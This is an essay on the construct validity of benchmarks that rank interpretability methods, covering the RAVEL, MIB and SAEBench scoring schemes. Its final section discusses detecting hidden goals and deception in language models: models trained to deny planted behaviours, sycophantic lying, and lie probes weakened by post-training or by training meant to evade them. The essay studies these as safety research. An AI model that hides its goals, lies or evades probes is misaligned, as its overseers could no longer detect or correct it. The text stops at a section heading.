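# Construct validity of benchmarks that rank interpretability methods

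## What does a ranking of interpretability methods claim?

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. An interpretability method is a procedure that finds or reads a concept in those numbers. Researchers have proposed many such methods and built benchmarks to compare them. A benchmark gives every method the same task, scores each method's output, and ranks the methods by score. Many of the tasks concern factual attributes, which are properties of an entity that have a known correct value, such as the continent a city lies on.

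People who work on AI safety mostly want to find deception and hidden goals, which a model pursues without disclosing them, rather than factual attributes such as a city's continent. Nobody knows the correct answers about either for an ordinary deployed model, so nobody can check directly which method finds them best. Rankings on factual attributes are the available evidence, and readers may infer from them that if method A beats method B at isolating a city's continent, A is also the better choice for finding a hidden goal.

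That may be right, but it does not follow from the ranking. Psychologists face the same difficulty with any test of anxiety or intelligence, where the score is easy to obtain but what it is meant to measure cannot be observed directly. Since the 1950s, they have worked on what would have to be true for inferences of this kind to hold.

### Activations, concepts and methods

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector or activation, for every word or part of a word. The activations for "Paris" presumably contain information that lets the model answer "Europe", but researchers disagree about the form it takes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several candidates. Early work looked at single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common alternative treats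 a concept as a direction in the space of activations. If we multiply each entry of a direction **v** by the matching entry of an activation **a** and add up the products, the total should rise and fall with the property that **v** represents. A direction for "lies in Europe" would give a high total for Paris and a low one for Nairobi.

The main families of methods search in different ways. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. For continents, a researcher collects activations for a few hundred city names, labels each one with its continent and fits the classifier. If the classifier then does well on new cities, the activations contain the information, although the model may not use it. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the directions along which activations vary most, and the continent will be among them only if it accounts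 for much of the variation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units, and its users hope that each unit will stand for one concept.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labels and interventions. It replaces part of the activation from a prompt about Paris with the same part from a prompt about Nairobi, then checks whether the model now answers "Africa". From many such swaps, called interchange interventions, it learns which subspace of the activation (set of directions) represents the continent. Steering adds a vector to the activations to change what the model does, and the change gives some evidence of what the vector represents. Other tools describe activations in words, so a researcher doesn't have to name the concept beforehand.

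These methods do not support equally strong conclusions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, rates techniques that repeatedly intervene on the model highest for causal evidence, but they also need the most compute. Projecting activations onto the model's vocabulary needs little compute, but the evidence it gives is mainly correlational. Probing falls somewhere between. A benchmark has to score these different outputs on one scale. RAVEL and MIB, both described in later sections, do this by intervention. In the relevant part of MIB, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the organisers intervene on the concept where the method has located it and measure whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

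### Constructs, reliability and validity

A construct is an ability or property that testers want a score to measure but cannot observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, had attributes of people in mind, such as proneness to anxiety. A ranking of interpretability methods scores the methods, so the construct is a method's ability to find a certain kind of concept. It is easy to confuse this ability with the concept itself, which is inside the language model and just as hard to observe.

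Reliability is the degree to which a score repeats when nothing relevant has changed. If method A beats method B with one random seed and loses with the next, the ranking is unreliable. A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers often conflate reliability with validity, according to Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019). This may be partly because reliability is more convenient to study. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, cites the explanation that test theorists give reliability much more attention because its mathematics is rigorous and it depends only on the test data, whereas validity requires judgement.

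Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate such evidence with an invented example. Scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam, so X might measure proneness to anxiety, or perhaps academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Such agreement between different measures of the same construct is evidence of convergent validity. X also has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which counts against the ambition interpretation. This is evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different constructs agree less than measures of the same one.

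In interpretability, convergent validity would mean that two different scoring procedures for the continent task rank the methods in roughly the same order. Discriminant validity is more awkward to apply, because someone choosing a tool for an audit hopes that rankings on facts and rankings on goals will agree. Agreement would be encouraging if it came from a general skill at finding concepts, but it would mean little if it came from both benchmarks using the same scoring procedure. Psychologists distinguish these cases with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several constructs that are each measured in several ways.

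Criterion evidence compares a score with an outcome that the tester cares about for its own sake. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, an employer does not care how well applicants manipulate blocks, but their scores on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. For interpretability methods, the nearest thing to a criterion is success on a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour. A criterion can also be weak. Cronbach and Meehl consider checking a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings, and note that the psychiatrist samples the patient's behaviour about as imperfectly as the test does. Model organisms raise a similar doubt, since a planted goal may differ from one that arises unintentionally.

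### Valid for what?

Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores and the actions they base on them, not "a property of the test or assessment as such". The same scores can therefore support one claim but not another.

Kane gives the example of a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. The practice assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the relevant algebra without much error, and that the pass mark is in the right place. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course teaches what it should. If that course is useless, the placement might not help students even if the test measures algebra very well. Similarly, a benchmark might support the claim that A isolates continents better than B in a given model without supporting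 the advice to use A in a safety audit.

Messick names two ways a score can go wrong. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of its construct. This is the obvious worry if someone reads a benchmark of facts about cities as a measure of skill at finding concepts in general. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. A scoring procedure based on interchange interventions could produce it, because DAS trains on interchange interventions and PCA does not. Part of DAS's lead might then come from training on the same kind of intervention used for scoring. Whether that part counts as irrelevant depends on the claim, since such training is a real advantage for someone who wants to control a model by intervening on it.

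### Three accounts of validity

Theorists agree that scores need supporting evidence but disagree about what it has to show. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of relations it is expected to have with other constructs and with observable things. A measure is supported when its correlations match the network. Validity is then a matter of degree, and arithmetic can sometimes put limits on it. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the theory holds that creativity is independent of such knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, the same calculation suggests that creativity accounts for at least 36 per cent. The share due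 to creativity is then between 36 and 84 per cent, a wide range but more informative than calling the test valid.

Messick and Kane start from how the score is used. Kane asks the tester to write out all the reasoning from score to decision, including its assumptions, and then collect evidence for the assumptions that look weakest. This guards against gathering whatever evidence is easiest to get and treating it as a complete answer, a habit he criticises.

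*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects both approaches as too concerned with meaning and correlation. It argues that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a property of the test, contrary to Messick, and researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores. This is a demanding standard for a ranking of interpretability methods, because methods would have to have an ability to find factual attributes, and differences in that ability would have to cause the order in the table. If one method scores well because it makes good use of labels and another because it suits a particular layer, there may be no single ability for the ranking to measure.

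Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends Cronbach and Meehl's account for benchmarks that test language models on capabilities such as reasoning. He thinks the causal account assumes too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Interpretability research, which might be expected to locate such attributes, has in his view so far isolated mainly narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. Against Messick and Kane, he argues that an account centred on use gives little help in working out what the construct is. Borsboom's side objects to networks that correlations are never enough. Freiesleben concedes that correlations do not establish a cause, but argues that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations,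 so a measure that fails the correlational test is doubtful on either view.

Freiesleben's argument applies only partly to rankings of interpretability methods. He can use a mature theory of human abilities to predict which capabilities should go together, but interpretability has no comparable theory of its methods. He also counts it as an advantage that running another benchmark on the same language model is easy. Interpretability methods are scarcer than models and take more work to adapt to a new task. The BlackboxNLP shared task drew ten methods, spread over two tracks, and a correlation across so few is a rough estimate. Freiesleben acknowledges that, even in his own case, when the correlations don't match the predictions, the data alone can't show whether the benchmark or the theory is at fault. He would suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

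Kane's approach is the most useful starting point for choosing an audit tool, because the question is about a decision and the weak assumption is easy to overlook. The correlations that Cronbach and Meehl call for are then the natural way to test most links in the chain. Freiesleben himself mentions proposals to treat the accounts as complementary.

Practice falls short of all three. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53.4 per cent of the articles presented evidence of construct validity and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those benchmarks rank models, not interpretability methods, so the figures are at most a hint of what to expect here. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists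 follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice either.

### The inference, step by step

Written out in Kane's manner, the reasoning from "A beats B on continents" to "use A to look for hidden goals" has three steps.

1. The score is repeatable. A would still beat B with another random seed or a fresh sample of cities.
2. The score reflects the ability to find factual attributes. A's lead comes from that ability and would survive a change of scoring procedure.
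3. The ability carries over to safety-relevant concepts. Whatever makes A good at finding continents also makes it good at finding a goal or a deception.

In Kane's terms, inferring that a result is repeatable is generalization from the observations made to others like them. Reading the score as an ability is a theory-based inference. Moving from continents to goals is extrapolation, because performance on goals may differ from the tested performance in important ways. Choosing A also involves a value judgement that a score can't determine, such as how many false alarms an auditor can tolerate.

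Each step needs its own evidence, and moderately good evidence for every step can support the conclusion less than it seems to. Suppose that across many methods the benchmark score correlates 0.7 with the ability to find factual attributes, and that this ability correlates 0.7 with the ability to find hidden goals. Both correlations are high by the standards of psychology, but the correlation between the benchmark score and the ability to find hidden goals could still be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1. If the other influences on the score are unrelated to the ability to find hidden goals, the correlation is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ability the auditor needs.

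## How do benchmarks built on facts score a method?

The meaning of a method's lead on the continent attribute depends on how the benchmark scored each method's output. Much of the evidence on factual attributes comes from one dataset, RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), which both MIB and the SAEBench suite reuse.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can separate the attributes that an activation mixes together. With a good method, a researcher could change the continent the model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city.

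### Entities, prompts and splits

The dataset covers five types of entity.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form | 986 | 60 |
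| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

Some attributes are closely related. A city's country determines its continent, and its time zone is a good clue to its country. Latitude and longitude are much less informative about each other, although their answers look alike.

An attribute prompt leads the model to state one attribute, as in "Paris is in the continent of". An entity prompt only mentions the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". Huang and colleagues wrote the attribute prompts in several formats and sampled the entity prompts from Wikipedia.

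Half the data is used for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, and it is divided in two ways. The entity split tests the method on new cities with familiar prompt wording, while the context split tests it on familiar cities with new wording. New entities are a much harder test for some attributes than for others. On the language model Llama2-7B, a linear probe gave the right continent for 96 per cent of unseen cities and the right country for 78 per cent, but the right longitude for only 13 per cent. It never gave the right past tense of an unseen verb, because almost every verb has its own past tense and the probe could not learn the right label from other verbs. With familiar entities, the same kind of probe reached at least 99 per cent on every attribute, presumably because it could memorise the answers.

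A method can't find a fact that the model lacks, so Huang and colleagues keep the entities and templates on which the model is most accurate. For Llama2-7B, this left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities. The model's accuracy on the remaining data was 94 to 97 per cent, depending on the entity type.

### Swapping Paris for Tokyo

Suppose a method identifies a feature in one layer of the model as the feature for "continent". To test this, a researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo". They then run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", replace the feature's value at "Paris" with the recorded one, and let the model complete the sentence. If it outputs "Asia" instead of "Europe", the feature encodes the continent.

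The same swap should not change how the model completes "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", the feature separates continent from language, but if it answers "Japanese", the swap has also transferred Tokyo's language.

RAVEL's formulas count these outcomes. Let *x* be the prompt about the first entity, *E* (Paris), and *x′* the prompt about the second, *E′* (Tokyo). Write II(*F*, *x*, *x′*) for the model's answer to *x* after feature *F* takes its value from *x′*, and *A*(*E*) for the correct value of attribute *A* for entity *E*. Then, with "share" meaning the share of test pairs:

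Cause(*A*, *F*) = share with II(*F*, *x*, *x′*) = *A*(*E′*), where *x* asks for *A*

Iso(*A*, *F*) = average over every other attribute *B* of the share with II(*F*, *x*, *x′*) = *B*(*E*), where *x* asks for *B*

Disentangle(*A*, *F*) = ½ × [Cause(*A*, *F*) + Iso(*A*, *F*)]

As an example with invented counts, suppose a continent feature is tested on 200 pairs for each of three attributes. On continent prompts, the answer changes to the second city's continent in 140 cases, so Cause is 0.70. The language stays correct in 180 cases and the country in 120, so Iso is the average of 0.90 and 0.60, or 0.75. The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Iso, or 0.725. RAVEL's cities have six attributes, so in practice Iso averages five shares. A method's final score averages Disentangle over the attributes of each entity type and then over the five types.

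Iso penalizes a method when changing one attribute also changes a related one. A perfect score for country would require a model to place Paris in Japan and still place it in Europe. If the model derives the continent from the country, a method that correctly finds the country loses points because the continent changes too. Time zones cause a more trivial problem, since names such as "Asia/Shanghai" begin with the continent. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible. All five supervised methods they tried had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, which suggests that the model itself entangles these attributes. If so, the highest achievable score is unknown, although it is the same for every method on a given model.

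Iso differs from discriminant validity, although both concern keeping different things apart. Iso describes a feature inside the language model. A high Iso for the continent feature means that swapping it leaves the other attributes unchanged. Discriminant validity concerns the scores that the benchmark gives to methods. Testing it would require comparing the ranking on RAVEL with a ranking on something else, such as how well each method fits a training objective. If the two rankings were nearly identical, RAVEL might be measuring that other thing, even if the top-ranked method had an Iso of 1.

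### How each method produces a feature

Each method must supply a featurizer, which re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, and choose which of those coordinates to use for the attribute. To see how methods differ, suppose a toy model has two neurons, and its activation is (2, 1) for Paris and (1, 8) for Tokyo.

The simplest baseline swaps the full activation. Paris becomes (1, 8), and the model should take on all of Tokyo's attributes together.

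Differential binary masking (DBM) keeps the neurons as coordinates and learns which of them to swap. If the mask selects the second neuron, Paris becomes (2, 8). During training the mask is soft, so each neuron gets a blend of its two values, and the procedure gradually pushes the blend towards one value or the other. The training loss is low when the model gives the second city's answer and when the mask selects few neurons.

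DAS can also use directions that cut across neurons. Suppose it has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8). The Paris activation measures 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along this direction, and the Tokyo activation measures 7. DAS moves Paris five units along the direction, to (5, 5), and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. No mask over the two neurons could produce that result. For *k* directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1 and stored as the rows of a matrix *W*, the swap is

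**h**_new = (*I* − *W*ᵀ*W*) **h**_Paris + *W*ᵀ*W* **h**_Tokyo

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. DAS starts from arbitrary directions, performs the swap, compares the model's answer with the desired one and adjusts *W* to reduce the error. Activations in Llama2-7B have 4,096 entries, and Huang and colleagues tried values of *k* from 32 to 2,048.

Ordinary DAS and DBM train only on prompts where the answer should change, so training doesn't penalize a continent feature that also carries the language. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task versions, MDAS and MDBM, which also train on prompts where the answer should stay the same. The multi-task loss adds the error on the target attribute to the average error on the others.

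The other methods do not train on swaps. PCA uses its principal components as coordinates, and the SAE uses its 16,384 units. Huang and colleagues trained one SAE for each entity type on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. Because an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, decoding can disturb the model even when the swap itself is harmless. The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) searches for the subspace whose removal makes the attribute hardest for a linear classifier to recover, and uses that subspace as the feature.

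Every method in this comparison relies on known values of an attribute to find that attribute. Huang and colleagues list PCA and the SAE as needing no supervision, and both do build their coordinates without it. But to identify the coordinates for "continent", the researchers fit a linear classifier to attribute labels such as "Paris: Europe" and keep the coordinates to which it gives enough weight. RLAP uses the same labels directly. DAS and DBM need counterfactual labels, which give the answer the model should produce after a particular swap.

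### The RAVEL ranking

Huang and colleagues ran all the methods on Llama2-7B, using layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. The last two columns break down the entity-split result for cities.

| Method | Labels | Entity split | Context split | Cause, cities | Iso, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | none | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| PCA | attribute, to choose components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
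| SAE | attribute, to choose units | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| RLAP | attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| DBM | counterfactual | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| MDBM | counterfactual, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | counterfactual | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDAS | counterfactual, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

Methods that train on swaps do best on the entity split, and MDAS leads on both splits. Huang and colleagues were not surprised that more supervision gave higher scores. These methods may score higher partly because they train on the same kind of intervention that the test uses. But DAS and DBM use the same kind of labels, so the four-point gap between them on the entity split is better evidence that directions work better than single neurons.

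A method can score nearly 50 without finding anything. If it returned an empty feature, every swap would leave the model unchanged. Its Cause would be near 0, but its Iso would equal the model's ordinary accuracy, which is about 95 per cent after filtering. The formula would give it roughly 48, or slightly more if some pairs of entities share a value. An empty feature would therefore score higher than PCA and the full swap, and about the same as the SAE and RLAP.

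Averaging Iso and Cause hides differences that would matter to someone using a feature. The SAE's language feature has an Iso of 91.8 and a Cause of 5.0, so the swap hardly ever changes the language. Its country feature has the reverse problem, with a Cause of 70.0 and an Iso of 40.4. An auditor who wants to know whether a concept is present at all would care more about the language feature's Cause of 5.0 than about its average of 48.4.

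Multi-task training raises Iso but lowers Cause somewhat. For country, DAS has a Cause of 83.8 but an Iso of only 30.1, so its feature usually changes other attributes as well. MDAS lowers Cause to 65.6 and raises Iso to 82.7. The drop in Cause is much larger on the past tense of unseen verbs, where MDAS scores 1.2 and DAS scores 92.0, but a high Iso keeps the Disentangle score for MDAS at about 45.

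Each method's score also depends partly on how well the researchers tuned the size of the feature, because swapping more dimensions generally raises Cause and lowers Iso. They chose the size on the tuning data. Huang and colleagues tested only one language model, and they recommend running RAVEL again on any new model before choosing a method for it.

### MIB and the high-level causal model

RAVEL checks answers against a table of facts. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to tasks with intermediate steps. One of its two tracks covers circuits, the sets of model components that carry out a task. The other, causal variable localization, ranks methods for finding concepts.

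Each task in this track has a high-level causal model, a short program that solves the task using named variables. For two-digit addition, one variable is the carry. In 17 + 25 = 42, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 13 + 24 = 37, the carry is 0. If we run the program on 17 + 25 but set the carry to its value from 13 + 24, it outputs 32. If a method has found the carry inside the language model, making the same swap there should make the language model answer 32 too.

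The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree:

IIA = share of pairs (*b*, *c*) on which the language model, run on *b* with its feature set from *c*, gives the same output as the program, run on *b* with its variable set from *c*

The multiple-choice task asks about the colours of objects and has two variables, the position of the correct answer and its label (the answer token). *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives the example of a question about coconuts with options labelled X, C, P and A, where the second is correct. A second question has options labelled K, B, Q and D, where the fourth is correct. Swapping the position variable should change the first question's answer from C to A, its own fourth label. Swapping the answer-token variable should change it to D. A method can therefore fail by finding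 the wrong one of two closely related concepts.

MIB's other tasks are the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of four-option school science questions, and indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports 100,000 training examples for the RAVEL portion and 110 for the multiple-choice task about colours. The shared task includes only combinations of model and task where the model's accuracy is at least 75 per cent.

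MIB uses only the cities from RAVEL, with country, continent and language as the variables. It chooses the principal components or SAE units with a mask trained on swaps, where RAVEL used a classifier. This change favors PCA and SAEs because they now use counterfactual labels too. The first number in each cell below is the average IIA over layers and counterfactual datasets, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

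| Method | Gemma-2 continent | Gemma-2 country | Gemma-2 language | Llama-3.1 continent | Llama-3.1 country | Llama-3.1 language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DBM on neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| DBM on PCA | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| DBM on SAE | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
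| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

The Gemma-2 model has 2 billion parameters and the Llama-3.1 model has 8 billion. DAS has the highest average in all six columns, four to nine points above masking on neurons. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS generally performs best and that SAE units are no better than ordinary neurons, except for continents in Gemma-2, where the SAE's best layer scores 72 against 71 for neurons. They also describe SAEs as highly variable, with results sometimes close to those of the best methods and sometimes close to those of the worst.

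The SAE's poor ranking in RAVEL can't be due only to choosing units with a classifier, since its results no longer rely on one. The mask on neurons also beats the mask on SAE units in most comparisons that use the same kind of training, which points to the SAE's coordinates or its reconstruction error.

MIB has a public leaderboard, which the organisers kept open after the 2025 shared task. For that task, one team submitted two variants of DAS to this track, both of which add a non-linear step to training. On Llama-3.1, the simpler variant averaged 84 for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language, nine to twelve points above DAS. The more complex variant scored within a point of the simpler one, but its featurizer is so flexible that it may partly learn the variable itself. Neither variant has a result on RAVEL for Gemma-2.

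### Where the expected answers come from

IIA compares only final outputs and, as Muratore and Mathis observe, does not test the program's variables or intermediate steps. Researchers still have to write the whole program first, which commits them to an algorithm before they have studied the model. Muratore and Mathis instead ask the researcher only to list the possible answers and state a rule for which of them a swap should produce. The expected answer then comes from the unmodified model.

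For RAVEL, the rule is that the second city's value should replace the first's when the prompt asks for the chosen attribute, and otherwise nothing should change. Without using correct answers, this method performs about as well on MIB as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it tracks the model's own answers, including its mistakes, better than a subspace trained on correct answers does. So a high score on MIB doesn't require an answer key, although the researcher still has to know which concept to look for and which answers that concept could produce.

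The mix of test pairs also affects what an accuracy figure means. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on a method for finding causal variables, reports separate scores for pairs where the variable changes and pairs where it doesn't. It criticises MIB and earlier work for mixing the two, because a method that has found nothing gets every unchanged pair right. If 80 per cent of the pairs called for no change, such a method could score 80 per cent. RAVEL's separate Cause and Iso figures avoid this problem as long as readers look at both.

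A high intervention score can also come from the training objective. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures how far swapping a learned part of an activation moves the model's preference from the old answer to the new one, and compares this with the effect of swapping the whole activation. On CausalGym, another benchmark based on interventions, the typical DAS score is two to three times that of the full swap, even though one would expect swapping the whole to have at least as much effect as swapping any part.

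Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when a swap is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the full swap. In one example about film reviews, a direction learned by DAS just before the output moves the answer 3.0 times as far as the full swap, so the remaining directions must move it back by about 2.0 times the full swap's effect. DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the new answer, so training favours directions with exaggerated effects. On RAVEL's task of naming a city's language, with Llama-3.2-3B, the learned direction had a larger effect than the full swap on all 100 test pairs. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the full swap's effect instead of maximising the effect of the learned direction.

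This gives a specific reason why DAS might score well without isolating a concept more cleanly. Masking in RAVEL uses the same loss, so the concern may apply there too, although Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it only for DAS. The concern doesn't overturn the RAVEL or MIB rankings. IIA records only whether the answer is the expected one, so it often doesn't show the excess, and a full swap would score badly on RAVEL anyway because it changes every attribute.

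### SAEBench compares SAEs with one another

RAVEL and MIB compare SAEs with other methods, but researchers who build SAEs mostly want to know which SAE design is best. They have usually judged designs by how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of active units. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, argue that this accuracy is too little evidence of how useful an SAE is in practice. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics.

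| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | how well a description written by a language model predicts when a unit is active |
| Sparse probing | how well one unit, or a few, can classify a labelled concept such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | how far other units take over a concept from the unit that should represent it |
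| RAVEL | whether swapping units changes one attribute and leaves others alone |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing units removes knowledge of dangerous biology and spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether switching off a few units removes an unwanted signal, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether switching off the units for one class affects only that class's classifier |

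For the RAVEL metric, Karvonen and colleagues use cities, with the attributes country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with country of birth, field and gender. They keep the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate. They then train a multi-task mask that selects which SAE units to swap, using 7,000 examples, in half of which the swap should change the answer. The score is the average of Cause and Iso, as before, on another 3,000 examples. The selection step is the same for every SAE, so differences in score should mostly reflect the SAEs.

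A combination of MDAS and MDBM, included as a reference point, scores 0.87. It trained for ten passes over the data, compared with two for the SAE masks, because it has more parameters. Its score can't be compared directly with the 60.1 for MDAS in the original benchmark, because the language model, attributes and training differ.

The Matryoshka SAE, which learns concepts at several levels of generality, did best on RAVEL and four other metrics at the usual numbers of active units. It was worse than some rivals at rebuilding activations, so the traditional measure would have ranked it too low. The ranking also depends on the number of active units. RAVEL scores were best with more than 400, whereas researchers typically use between 20 and 200, and automated interpretability scores tend to be higher with fewer. Someone who wants units that people can read might therefore choose a different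 SAE from someone who wants clean interventions.

Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight metrics into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary. Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, finds two of the metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, too unreliable to use at their standard settings.

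## How do goals and deception differ from facts as things to find?

In RAVEL and MIB, researchers have already named and labelled every concept, and the model answers correctly when asked about it. An auditor looking for a hidden goal may have neither labels nor correct answers. How well a method that can find a fact, such as a city's continent, would find a hidden goal depends on how much its success relied on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), leaves open whether current methods suit the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

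Goals and deception also differ from each other. Deception happens in particular replies, so one model can supply both deceptive and honest examples. But a goal may be present in every reply, leaving researchers with no replies without the goal to use as examples.

| Property | Continent of a city | Hidden goal | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | in any atlas | known if someone planted the goal | depends on the model's beliefs and intentions |
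| Named in advance | yes | often not | yes, though its subject may be unknown |
| Where it shows | one output token | many replies | a reply, compared with what the model believes |
| Matched inputs | change the city | require knowledge of the goal | easy for lies told on instruction |
| Dependence on context | little | may vary with role and situation | varies with role and situation |
| Concealment | none | the model may deny the goal | part of the behaviour |

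### What the differences do to a method

In a factual benchmark, researchers use labels both to train methods and to check their results. For goals, researchers can get labels by planting a goal in a model organism. They then know which behaviour they trained, but the model may have learned it without having anything that should be called a goal.

Someone who doesn't know what to look for can use a supervised method only on a list of guesses. An SAE could reveal a concept that nobody had thought of. But RAVEL and MIB use labels to choose the SAE's units, whereas an auditor would have to pick them out of thousands by reading descriptions or examples. Neither benchmark scores that skill, so DAS's lead over SAEs on continents could shrink or reverse in an open-ended search. AI safety benchmarks have a similar gap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues,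 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 tested for risks specified in advance, while only two looked for entirely unforeseen ones.

A model can name a continent in one token, which gives DAS an exact training signal at a known position. A goal might show only as a slight tendency across hundreds of conversations. The researcher then has to choose among thousands of activations and have a judge grade long replies, which adds noise. Methods that learn from the result of each activation swap, such as DAS, are probably affected most.

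A lie can have the same wording as an honest answer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied replies in which Llama-3.3-70B denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The reply "I do not know the answer." was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. But in the full dataset, denials were much more common among lies than among honest answers, and checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5.) A method could therefore do well by tracking the wording. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only identical replies, directions built from honest and deceptive role-play did no better on Llama than random directions.

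Whether a classifier separates true from false answers can also depend on the preceding conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier to separate true from false answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model, Gemma 3 27B. The classifier still separated the general answers correctly, but for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" it now scored the false answers as more factual, even though its training data included prompts that told the model to answer everything backwards. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a problem of construct validity. RAVEL's context split wouldn't reveal it, because the split changes the wording around a city but not the role the model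 is playing.

Finally, RAVEL keeps only facts that the model states correctly, while a hidden goal may be one the model has learned to deny. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours, trains each model not to confess. This hurts methods that rely on asking the model, and it is a main reason for wanting methods that read activations. But training can also change the representation that those methods read. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on other kinds of truth could detect sycophantic lying, in which a model drops its own answer for the one the user prefers. The AUROC was 0.74 in two Llama models before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards. Training designed to hide lies from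 probes could have a larger effect, since ordinary post-training isn't meant to do that.

### A pair for "continent" and a pair for "attachment"

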